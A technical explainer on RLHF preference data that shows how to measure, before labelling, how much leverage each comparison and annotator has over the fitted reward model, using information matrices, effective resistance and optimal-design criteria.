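# Choosing preference comparisons so that no single annotator has outsized influence

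## How do comparisons become a policy, and who decides what is asked?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers fit a statistical model to those marks, then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce the kind of response the annotators favoured. Researchers call the adjusted model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

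A comparison, or query, is a prompt with two responses. Labels cost money, so someone has to decide which comparisons to ask, how often, and which annotators to ask. These decisions make up the design, and they determine how much any one annotator can influence the policy.

### From one answer to a policy

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A offers comfort through the user's faith, while response B is secular and points out that healing takes time. An annotator picks A.

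To learn from that pick, developers assume that each response has a hidden reward r, a number for how good it is, and that annotators choose the higher reward more often than not. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

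A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it by maximum likelihood, looking for the parameters that maximize the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all labelled comparisons. Much of the theory uses a simpler, linear reward, r = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists features of prompt x and response y, and θ holds a weight for each feature. Fitting θ is then ordinary logistic regression on z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), the difference in features between responses A and B.

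Then comes the policy. Developers could simply push for the highest reward, but the reward model has errors and the policy would learn to exploit them. So they maximise expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this step. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give the known solution:

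π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when you divide one response's probability by another's, so the odds of A against B are the reference odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Dividing by a small β makes the policy very sensitive to differences in reward. With β = 0.1, raising the reward of A by 0.1 multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, so even odds become 73 to 27. Raising it by 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20. By contrast, a reward lead of 0.1 barely changes what annotators choose, since they pick A 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

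Suppose forty people split evenly between A and B on one comparison, and the reward model is fitted only to their answers. The fitted reward difference is zero. If one person switches from B to A, the split becomes 21 to 19, the fitted difference becomes ln(21/19), or 0.10, and the optimal policy's odds for A rise 2.7-fold. Real reward models share their parameters across many thousands of comparisons, which usually dilutes the effect of a single label, and real training only approximates the optimum. Still, the formula amplifies small differences in reward, so an error too small to notice in the labels can visibly change the policy.

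Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the labels, without training a reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and developers can put the policy's log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The labels enter through the same likelihood as before, so the choice of comparisons matters no less. Han and colleagues prove, under smoothness and coverage assumptions and with enough labels, that how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one depends on the design through a single matrix.

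### What a set of comparisons can pin down

That matrix is a close relative of the information matrix M, which records how precisely the comparisons pin down each direction of θ. For the logistic model,

M = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where p is the probability that the annotator picks A. The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted weights. The same sum appears in Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of an online textbook on preference learning, with an identity matrix added to stand for prior beliefs.

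For example, let θ₁ be the weight on religious consolation and θ₂ the weight on practical advice. A developer asks 100 comparisons. In 90 of them, the responses differ only by one unit of practical advice, so z = (0, 1). In the other 10, they differ only by one unit of religious consolation, so z = (1, 0). If annotators are close to evenly split, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, and M is diagonal, with entries of 2.5 for θ₁ and 22.5 for θ₂. The standard errors are 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63 for θ₁ and 1/√22.5 ≈ 0.21 for θ₂, so the uncertainty in the weight on religious consolation is three times as large.

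M is a sum over comparisons, so it can be split into parts M_i, one for each annotator. If all ten religious comparisons went to one person who answered nothing else, that person would supply 10% of the labels but all of the information about θ₁, which a count of labels would not show.

Features can also occur together. If the religious response always has more practical advice too, then z = (1, 1) each time. Twenty such comparisons give a matrix with 5 in all four places, which has no inverse. They provide information about the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not about how it is divided between the two weights. Comparisons in which one response is very likely to be chosen provide little information of any kind. At p = 0.95, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475, less than a fifth of its value at 0.5. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* connect this point to active learning, the practice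 of picking the most informative questions as labelling goes on.

Before collecting any answers, a developer can use a rough guess at the rewards to compute M and estimate an annotator's leverage, which is how far their comparisons could move the fitted model.

### Who chooses the questions

Different people usually choose the prompts, the response pairs, the number of repetitions and the annotators.

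Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took most prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions, and allowed at most 200 prompts per user ID. This cap limits the influence of the people who write prompts, but not of the annotators who judge responses. The customers mostly came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers wrote the prompts and then judged the responses. Participants did the same for PRISM, a dataset on contested and value-laden topics that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. An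 annotator who writes the prompt influences which directions of θ their own judgments will inform.

Models supply the responses, and developers decide which of them to pair. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking. These comparisons were so correlated that the reward model overfitted after one pass through the shuffled data. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a ranking together and divided the loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses carries no more total weight than a ranking of four. Han and colleagues observe that responses are cheap to generate but labels are expensive, so they propose generating a large pool of responses (eight already give 28 possible pairs) and paying for labels only on the informative pairs.

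A large pool of responses can still lack the contrasts that matter. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models and checked them against two broad dimensions of human values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values, and 30% contained one that stressed physical and economic security over self-expression. When they instead asked a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If no pair differs along some direction, M is zero in that direction regardless of who the annotators are. If only a few pairs differ along it, the few people who happen to receive them determine that part of the reward.

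Collecting more labels for each comparison leaves less budget for new comparisons. To limit cost, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. By contrast, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar model outputs are, collected 25 ratings for each response it scored. With only one answer per comparison, a developer has a hard time telling an unusual annotator from an unusual question.

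The developer usually chooses the annotators, often through a labelling vendor. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers. Whether that is sensible depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) considers three purposes. Annotators might stand in for the designers, supply evidence about some independent standard, or exercise an authority of their own. Removing people who disagree with the designers fits the first purpose and defeats the last. A developer who wants a stand-in may also be happy to rely on one excellent labeller, but a developer who wants to represent a population should not give one person that much influence.

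### How many people stood behind the data

| Dataset | Collected by | Annotators | Comparisons | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | from rankings on 33,000 prompts | mostly 1 |
| HH | Bai and colleagues | 115 | 169,352 | 1 |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

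The counts for HH come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared it with their own dataset. They make the work look more evenly shared than it was. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their data, and then kept working with a select group of these prolific workers. If that share held across all 169,352 comparisons, the twenty averaged nearly 6,800 labels each, about 4% of the total, and the others about 360. The work was also uneven for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Its demonstrations and comparisons came from 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half.

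Label counts per annotator look far flatter in the later public datasets. PRISM asked every participant for six conversations, and its median annotator gave 19 comparisons. In Community Alignment the median is 67 and the mean works out at 65, which leaves little room for a long tail of heavy labellers. A median annotator there holds about 0.03% of the labels, less than a hundredth of the share of a prolific HH worker. Flat counts do not guarantee a flat M, though. PRISM has one annotator per prompt and lets people choose their own topics, so very few people may supply all the comparisons on a rare topic.

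Outsiders mostly cannot do these calculations for current commercial models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, cites an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Careless, dissenting and strategic annotators

Annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models as judging some items properly and flipping a coin on the rest. Suppose response A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, so that a careful annotator picks A 88% of the time. An annotator who pays attention to half the items picks A 69% of the time, and the fitted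 difference shrinks to 0.8, because coin flips pull rewards towards zero without favouring anyone's preferences.

That model is probably too optimistic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. People who have no real opinion on a question still have to choose an answer, and wording or presentation order can influence their choice.

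Some disagreement between annotators is honest dissent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from error or inattention, from signal, which comes from the annotator's beliefs and experience. Plenty of disagreement goes beyond near-ties. In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset with several annotators per example, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of examples, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

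A strategic annotator gives whatever answers move the final policy towards their own preferences, whether or not those answers are truthful. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea. Annotator i has true weights θ_i and values a policy by the average reward it earns under those weights. The comparisons are fixed in advance. A truthful annotator's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with θ_i, while a misreporting annotator's labels follow it with other weights, chosen because the resulting policy scores better under θ_i. A training rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This threat is narrower than data poisoning, because a strategic annotator controls only their own labels and has a specific goal for the policy, while a poisoning attacker may corrupt any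 small fraction of the dataset and need not care about the policy at all.

Asking the same question twice, or in different words, helps expose careless annotators but does little to expose strategic ones, who can keep their answers consistent. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the labels alone cannot distinguish a strategic annotator from a sincere dissenter, because someone who really held the weights the strategist pretends to hold would produce answers with the same statistics. Any limit based only on the labels must therefore apply equally to both.

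## How can one annotator's leverage be measured before anyone answers?

A developer can compute the information matrix M before labelling starts by guessing the weights w = p(1 − p). If they have no idea which response people will prefer, they can set p = 1/2, which gives w = 1/4.

### The leverage of one comparison

A comparison with feature difference z and weight w has leverage

h = w · zᵀ M⁻¹ z

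Here M sums over every comparison in the design, including this one. The factor zᵀ M⁻¹ z approximates the variance of the fitted reward difference between the two responses. Leverage is therefore high when the other comparisons provide little information about that difference.

In the earlier example, the diagonal entries of M were 22.5 for practical advice and 2.5 for religious consolation. Each comparison about practical advice has leverage 0.25/22.5 = 1/90, and each one about religious consolation has leverage 0.25/2.5 = 1/10. One answer about religious consolation can therefore move the weight for that topic nine times as far as one answer about practical advice can move the weight for practical advice.

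Leverage, written h, comes from linear regression, where each answer is a number. If someone raises their answer by 1, the model's fitted value for that item rises by exactly h. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) shows that deleting the answer and refitting the model increases the gap between the answer and its fitted value from u to u/(1 − h). That is an 11% increase at h = 0.1 and a doubling at h = 0.5. At h = 1 the fitted value always equals the answer, so a developer who checks for large gaps will never find a bad answer with that leverage.

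In the Bradley–Terry model this holds only approximately. Flipping one answer shifts the fitted reward difference by about h/w, which is 4h when annotators are evenly split. If forty people answer the same single comparison, each has leverage 1/40, so the formula gives a shift of 0.10, which agrees with the exact value of ln(21/19) in the earlier example. The approximation gets worse as h grows.

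Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. It also equals the largest fraction of the information about any one direction that the comparison supplies, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) notes. And the leverages of all comparisons have a fixed total:

sum of w · zᵀ M⁻¹ z = trace(M⁻¹ · sum of w · z zᵀ) = trace(M⁻¹ M) = d

where d is the number of parameters. Where M has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place, and the total drops to the number of identifiable parameters, meaning the independent combinations of weights that the comparisons can pin down.

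Collecting more labels spreads the same total leverage over more answers, and the choice of comparisons determines how evenly it is spread. If a developer fits a linear reward with 4,096 features to the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, the average leverage is 4,096/169,352, or about 0.024, but the leverage of an individual comparison could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Comparisons as wires in a circuit

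Leverage is easier to picture when the developer gives each of n fixed responses its own reward, with no shared features. The responses are then points in a graph, and the comparisons are lines between them. Only reward differences matter, so if the comparisons connect all the responses, there are n − 1 identifiable parameters.

Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, treat such a graph as an electrical circuit. For responses A and B, the steps are:

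1. Turn every comparison into a wire with conductance w, and so with resistance 1/w. An evenly split comparison has resistance 4.
2. Push one unit of current in at A and take it out at B.
3. Apply Ohm's law, by which the current in each wire is its conductance times the voltage difference between its ends. Apply Kirchhoff's law, by which as much current leaves each of the other points as enters it. Together the two laws give the equation M v = z, where v lists the voltages and z has 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 elsewhere.
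4. Solve for v and read off the voltage difference between A and B. This is the effective resistance R, and it equals zᵀ M⁺ z, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M.

The leverage of a comparison between A and B is therefore w · R. By Ohm's law, this is the fraction of the current from A to B that flows through the comparison's own wire, while the rest flows through other responses. Leverage is low when many low-resistance paths connect A and B through other responses, and it is 1 when no other path connects them.

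Spielman and Srivastava thinned out large graphs without changing their behaviour much by sampling lines in proportion to w · R. They prove that these products add up to n − 1 and mention a link to spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of n − 1 comparisons that connects all the responses, so removing any one comparison would split the responses into two unconnected groups. If all comparisons have equal weight, the leverage of each one is the chance that a randomly drawn spanning tree includes it.

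### One comparison between two groups

Take six responses in two groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. Annotators compare every pair within each group ten times, which makes 60 labels. One more comparison, between C and D, joins the groups. Suppose all the comparisons are evenly split.

Ten comparisons of A with B have a combined conductance of 2.5, so the direct route has resistance 0.4. The detour through C has resistance 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is a conductance of 1.25. The conductances of parallel routes add, so the effective resistance between A and B is 1/(2.5 + 1.25), or about 0.267. The pair's leverage is 2.5 × 0.267 = 2/3, and each of its ten comparisons has a leverage of 1/15.

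Current can flow from C to D only through the joining comparison, so that comparison has leverage 1. More generally, any row of data with a component orthogonal to all other rows has leverage 1, and removing it lowers the rank (*Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation*, 2014). Here, removing the joining comparison would leave nothing to connect the rewards of one group to those of the other.

The six pairs have leverage 2/3 each, which makes 4, and the joining comparison adds 1, giving the expected total of 6 − 1 = 5. The joining comparison's single label, one of 61, therefore has 20% of all the leverage, fifteen times as much as any other label.

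If ten annotators answered the joining comparison instead of one, each would have leverage 1/10, because the pair would still have leverage 1 in total. *Computing Lewis Weights to High Precision by Fixed-Point Iteration* (2026) states more generally that splitting a row of data into k equal copies gives each copy 1/k of the row's leverage. A developer could also join the groups in a second place, for example between A and F. Current from C to D then has a detour with resistance 0.267 + 4 + 0.267 = 4.53, and a little under half of it takes the detour.

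| How the groups are joined | Labels in total | Resistance between C and D | Leverage of each joining label | Its share of all leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–D once | 61 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| C–D twice | 62 | 2 | 0.50 | 10% |
| C–D once, A–F once | 62 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 10.6% |
| C–D ten times | 70 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2% |

Comparing a different pair of responses across the groups reduces the leverage of the original joining comparison almost as much as repeating it would, because the responses within each group are already well connected. It also produces a new comparison, which may be worth more to the developer than a repeat. The sixty labels within the groups don't reduce that leverage, and buying more of them wouldn't either.

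As long as the guessed weights stay the same, adding a comparison never raises the leverage of those already in the design. This follows from Rayleigh's monotonicity law, under which adding a wire to a circuit cannot raise the effective resistance between any two points. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) includes this law in its collection of circuit facts.

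### When one label makes the estimate infinite

The Bradley–Terry model has no finite fit when the joining comparison has only one answer. If the annotator picks C, the likelihood of that answer is σ(r(C) − r(D)), which keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, and no other answer limits the gap. Chen restates the general condition, which Ford gave in 1957. A unique finite estimate exists if and only if, for every division of the responses into two sets, some response in each set has beaten some response in the other.

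Developers avoid this with a penalty on large rewards or, equivalently, a prior belief that rewards are moderate. One such penalty subtracts (λ/2)g² from the log-likelihood, where g is the reward gap between C and D. The fitted gap then satisfies σ(−g) = λg, which gives 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. The developer controls the size of the gap by choosing λ, but the annotator's one answer determines which group comes out ahead. If the policy is then trained with β = 0.1, a gap of 1.63 multiplies the odds in favour of the winner by about 12 million.

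Adding a penalty of λ = 0.1 to the information about g lowers the joining comparison's leverage from 1 to 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71, and the penalty accounts for the rest. The penalty pulls the estimated gap towards zero whatever the annotator thinks, so it limits how far they can move the estimate but gives no other annotator influence over the direction.

Ten labels on the joining comparison usually solve the problem. But if C's true reward is 2 higher than D's, each annotator picks C 88% of the time, and all ten pick C about 28% of the time. When all ten pick C, the estimate is still infinite without a penalty.

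### How resistance limits accuracy

Effective resistance also determines how accurately anyone can estimate rewards. Chen studied maximum-likelihood estimates for any connected comparison graph. With enough labels, the error in the estimated reward difference between two responses is at most about √R, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the largest true reward difference among the pairs compared. This nearly matches the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have, which is R here. A better unbiased fitting method therefore can't make up for a poorly connected design.

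Chen's theorem requires a condition on the whole graph that can be hard to check. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, replace it with a simpler one. Their bound on the error for responses i and j is

error ≤ C · [ √(e^κ · R · log n) + e^κ · (log n)² / λ₂ ]

where C is a constant, κ is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards, and λ₂ is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of M. (The smallest is always 0, because only reward differences matter.) The spectral gap measures how well connected the graph is as a whole, and it is small if the graph nearly falls into separate pieces. In the two-group example it is 0.16 with one joining label and 1.10 with ten. For large n, the bound holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/n², provided that κ stays bounded and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)².

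The √R term is specific to the pair. The λ₂ term comes from the curvature of the logistic function, which a linear approximation misses. Han, Luo and Xu show that this curvature can matter with an example that GPT-6 found. In it, two responses are each compared L times with each of n − 2 others, but never with each other. The resistance between them shrinks as n grows, because each added response creates another indirect path between them, but a bias of 3/(4L) remains however large n is. With 2,048 responses, this bias is a larger source of error than random errors in the labels until L reaches about 200. Low resistance therefore means that the random errors mostly cancel out, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right.

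They also tested the theory on 124,005 men's professional tennis matches played by 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024. Players have between 21 and 1,503 matches each, a 70-fold difference, but √R across all pairs of players ranges only from 0.095 to 0.638. For nine pairs they examined closely, the part of the error that the linear approximation misses was only 2% to 10% of √R, far less than the λ₂ term allows for. The leverages in this network add up to 1,075, or about 0.009 per match, so most single results could be reversed with little effect on the fitted strengths.

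Their analysis also bounds the error from guessing p. The true weight of a comparison lies between 1/(4e^κ) and 1/4, so leverages that a developer computes from label counts alone are right to within a factor of e^κ either way. That factor is 2.7 if rewards span a range of 1. For the tennis data, where κ is 4.96, it is about 140 in the worst case, so a pilot round to estimate rough rewards would be worthwhile. A comparison with no detours has a leverage of exactly 1 whatever the weights are, so its leverage needs no correction.

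The other by-product is a shortcut for estimating leverage. If the graph is well connected and no pair appears more than once, the effective resistance between i and j, counting each comparison as conductance 1, is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of comparisons that involve response i. A comparison between a response that appears in 5 comparisons and one that appears in 50 therefore has a leverage of roughly 0.2, most of it from the rarely used response. The shortcut fails for the two-group example, where C and D each appear in 21 comparisons and the formula gives about 0.1 instead of 1.

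### From comparisons to annotators

An annotator's total share is the sum of the leverages of their comparisons, divided by the sum for everyone:

total share of annotator i = trace(M⁻¹ M_i) / d

where M_i is the part of M that comes from annotator i. The shares of all annotators add up to 1. In the example with religious consolation, a person who answers all ten of those comparisons and nothing else has a total share of 10 × (1/10) / 2 = 50%, with 10% of the labels.

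Economists have the same problem with data that come in clusters, such as schools or states. For linear regression, MacKinnon and colleagues propose trace(M⁻¹ M_i) as the leverage of a cluster. They suggest that twice the average leverage is probably fine but five times the average probably isn't. If leverage was proportional to the number of labels, the roughly twenty prolific crowdworkers behind the HH data each held about 4% of the total, which is near five times the average of 0.87% for 115 annotators.

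MacKinnon and colleagues also describe how standard tests on clustered data go badly wrong when a few clusters are much larger than the rest, or when only a few clusters received the treatment under study. In the second case, the estimate of the treatment's effect depends on those few clusters alone. Preference data can have both problems. The prolific crowdworker is like the oversized cluster, and the only annotator to judge a rare topic is like the only treated cluster. Total share is a good way to find the prolific crowdworker, but it can miss the annotator with the rare topic.

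The directional share is meant to find that annotator. For any direction v of the parameters, vᵀ M v is the information that all the comparisons supply, and vᵀ M_i v is annotator i's part of it. The directional share is the largest fraction that the annotator holds in any direction:

directional share of annotator i = max over v of (vᵀ M_i v) / (vᵀ M v) = largest eigenvalue of M^(−1/2) M_i M^(−1/2)

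Total share is the average of that matrix's d eigenvalues, and directional share is the largest. So total share can't exceed directional share, but it can be as small as directional share divided by d.

Medical statisticians use fractions of this kind when they combine clinical trials. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Deriving percentage study weights in multi-parameter meta-analysis models*, split the information matrix into one part per study and compute each study's percentage weight in each estimate. In the notation used here, the weight of annotator i in an estimate of c·θ is

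(cᵀ M⁻¹ M_i M⁻¹ c) / (cᵀ M⁻¹ c)

Setting v = M⁻¹c turns this into the ratio above, so the directional share is the largest percentage weight an annotator has in any quantity that can be estimated from the model. Riley and colleagues stress that a study's weight can differ between parameters and recommend reporting the weights separately for each parameter. They consider this most useful when some studies may be outliers or have a high risk of bias, a concern much like the one about careless or strategic annotators.

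### Sole control of a direction

The directional share is 1 exactly when some direction depends on one annotator alone. If the share is 1, then vᵀ M_i v = vᵀ M v for some direction v with vᵀ M v > 0, so the sum of w(z·v)² over everyone else's comparisons is zero. All the weights are positive, so z·v = 0 for each of those comparisons, which means nobody else judged a pair of responses that differ along v. Conversely, if nobody else judged such a pair and annotator i did, the share is 1.

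If the developer drops that annotator, the model can no longer estimate anything that depends on v. MacKinnon and colleagues wrote software that drops each cluster in turn and prints a warning when a coefficient of interest can no longer be estimated. While the annotator stays in, no one can outvote them, so they can move the estimate along v as far as their answers and the penalty allow, which is the best possible position for a strategic annotator.

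Equal total shares don't rule this out. The two-group example can be extended to 31 groups of three responses, with ten comparisons for each pair inside a group and 30 single comparisons that join the groups into a chain. This design has 93 responses, 92 identifiable parameters and 960 labels. If each of 30 annotators gets 31 of the comparisons within groups and one of the joining comparisons, everyone has 32 labels and a leverage of 31/15 + 1 = 3.07, so all total shares are exactly 1/30. A developer who checked only label counts and total shares would miss that all 30 annotators have a directional share of 1, because each of them alone decides how the groups on one side of their joining comparison rank against the groups on the other side.

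Single annotators would have even more leverage in ordinary preference data if each response had its own reward. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison connects responses to different prompts. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so each annotator would be the only source of information about the prompts they judged. Reward models avoid this by sharing parameters across prompts, so that two people's answers about consolation on different prompts inform the same weight. How much this limits a single annotator's influence depends on how much the features overlap. If a rare topic has its own features, the rest of the data provides little information about it.

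When a model has many parameters, even an annotator who answers few comparisons can have a high directional share. If someone answers only one comparison, their directional share is the leverage of that comparison. In the HH calculation with 4,096 features, that is 2.4% for an average comparison, although the annotator's total share is 1/169,352, or 0.0006%. The directional share is larger because some direction always closely fits the few comparisons a person answered. A developer who wants to cap everyone's directional share at 1% would therefore need more labels or fewer features, however fairly they assigned the work.

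Many such directions hardly matter, because no prompt that users send depends on them. A more practical check is to list the reward differences that matter, for example between religious and secular answers to people in grief, and compute each annotator's percentage weight in each one. For any one difference, the weights also give an effective number of annotators, 1/(sum of squared weights). MacKinnon and colleagues report the equivalent figure for clusters. If one person holds half the weight and fifty others hold 1% each, the effective number is 3.9, although 51 people took part. A short list can still miss a direction that turns out to matter later, whereas the maximum over all directions includes every direction.

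None of these calculations uses an answer, so the developer can make them while there is still time to change who gets which question. An annotator with a high share may well agree with everyone else and change nothing, but that can only be found afterwards, with methods such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of particular answers on the fitted model. Standard optimal-design criteria don't take the shares into account. D-optimality, for instance, maximises the determinant of M, which is the same whether one person or a thousand people supplied the comparisons.

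## Do optimal-design criteria spread leverage or concentrate it?

Some optimal-design criteria spread leverage and others concentrate it. Optimal design is the branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take on a fixed budget, by choosing the design whose information matrix M scores best on some criterion. The best-known criterion, D-optimality, spreads leverage over the comparisons as evenly as possible. Two newer criteria for preference data aim at a good policy or at the right winner in every pair, and the designs that score best on them can have very uneven leverage. Even when leverage is spread equally over comparisons, one annotator can still have sole control of a direction.

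### Four classical criteria

D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible values for the whole weight vector θ. A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, which reduces uncertainty in the direction where the estimate of θ is least certain. G-optimality minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z in the pool of possible comparisons, which reduces uncertainty about the least certain reward difference.

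Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons and can pay for 100 labels. In 990 of the comparisons, the responses differ only in practical advice, by one unit. In the other 10, they differ only in religious consolation, by half a unit. Annotators are split almost evenly on every comparison.

A random draw of 100 comparisons contains no religious comparison 35% of the time and exactly one 39% of the time. When there is exactly one, it has leverage 1, because no other comparison in the draw informs the weight on religious consolation. The annotator who answers it has half of the total leverage but provides only 1% of the labels.

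| Design | Religious labels | Practical labels | Leverage of each religious label | Leverage of each practical label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw with one religious comparison | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0.010 |
| D-optimal or G-optimal | 50 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| A-optimal | 67 | 33 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| E-optimal | 80 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

The D-optimal design includes each of the ten religious comparisons five times. A difference of half a unit supplies only a quarter as much information as a full unit, so A-optimality and E-optimality include these comparisons even more often to compensate. That leaves fewer labels for practical advice, so each of those labels has more leverage.

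A-optimality and E-optimality also depend on units. If the developer measured religious consolation in half-units, both would give 50 labels to each topic. D-optimality, G-optimality and leverage stay the same whatever the units. Reward-model features usually come from inside a language model and have no natural units, which is a good reason to prefer D-optimality and G-optimality.

### Why D-optimal designs have equal leverage

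It is no accident that D-optimality and G-optimality agree in the table. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that they always agree, if the developer may split the budget in any proportions. Let π be the fraction of labels that each comparison receives, and V the sum of π · z zᵀ over the pool. If annotators are evenly split, the leverage of a label is zᵀV⁻¹z / n. The argument has four steps:

1. The leverages of all n labels add up to d, so zᵀV⁻¹z averages d over the labels and its largest value can't be below d.
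2. Moving a small fraction of the labels to a comparison z changes log det V at the rate zᵀV⁻¹z − d. In a D-optimal design no such move helps, so no comparison in the pool has a value above d.
3. The largest value is therefore exactly d, the lowest possible, which makes the design G-optimal. The converse holds because log det V is concave.
4. The comparisons that the design uses have an average value of d and none exceeds it, so they all equal d.

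Every label in a D-optimal design therefore has leverage d/n, and no design has a lower maximum. If the weights w = p(1 − p) differ between comparisons, the same argument works with √w · z in place of z. In practice, the developer has to round each comparison's share to a whole number of labels, which makes the leverages slightly unequal.

This also means at least one annotator in every design has a directional share of d/n or more, because an annotator's directional share is at least as large as the leverage of any comparison they answer.

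Box and Draper (1975), in *Robust Designs*, treated equal leverage as a goal in itself. They considered a linear regression with d parameters and n observations, one of which has a gross error of size c. If that observation has leverage h, the squared changes in all the fitted values add up to c²h. The average leverage is always d/n, so no design can reduce the average effect of such an error. They therefore proposed minimising the sum of squared leverages, so that the effect depends as little as possible on which observation has the error. A D-optimal design with exactly equal leverages also minimises this sum.

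Huber (1975), in *Robustness and Designs*, was more worried about errors in the model. A design that is optimal for an exactly straight line puts all its observations at the two ends of the range, and it can do worse than an even spread if the true relationship bends slightly. A D-optimal design for preferences can have the same weakness, since it never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, however large the pool. If a developer asks those few repeatedly, no single answer has much influence, but the answers give little evidence of whether the reward is linear in the features. In the example above, the developer can ask 50 different practical comparisons instead of one comparison 50 times, which adds variety without changing M.

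*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) turns the theorem into a procedure called ODPO. The developer embeds every available pair of responses and computes an approximately G-optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a design by repeatedly moving weight to the most useful comparison. The developer then sends each pair to the labellers as many times as its share of the budget requires, rounded up. The whole list is chosen before any answers are collected, which suits the way companies send out labelling work in batches.

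They measure success by the worst shortfall over all prompts, where the shortfall is the reward of the best available response minus the reward of the response that the fitted model picks. They prove that this worst shortfall is at most of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and that no other way of choosing n comparisons can guarantee a better rate. The bounds establish how the error shrinks, but their constants differ by a factor of almost 18,000, so a developer can't use them to decide how many labels to buy. Both bounds also assume n ≥ d², which with 4,096 features means at least 16.8 million labels, about a hundred times as many as in the HH data.

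The recommended approximation allows the largest zᵀV⁻¹z to be 1.5 times the optimum, so with evenly split annotators the highest leverage is about 1.5d/n. This guarantee requires seeing the whole pool first. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time, in a possibly adversarial order, no selection rule can make the worst shortfall go to zero.

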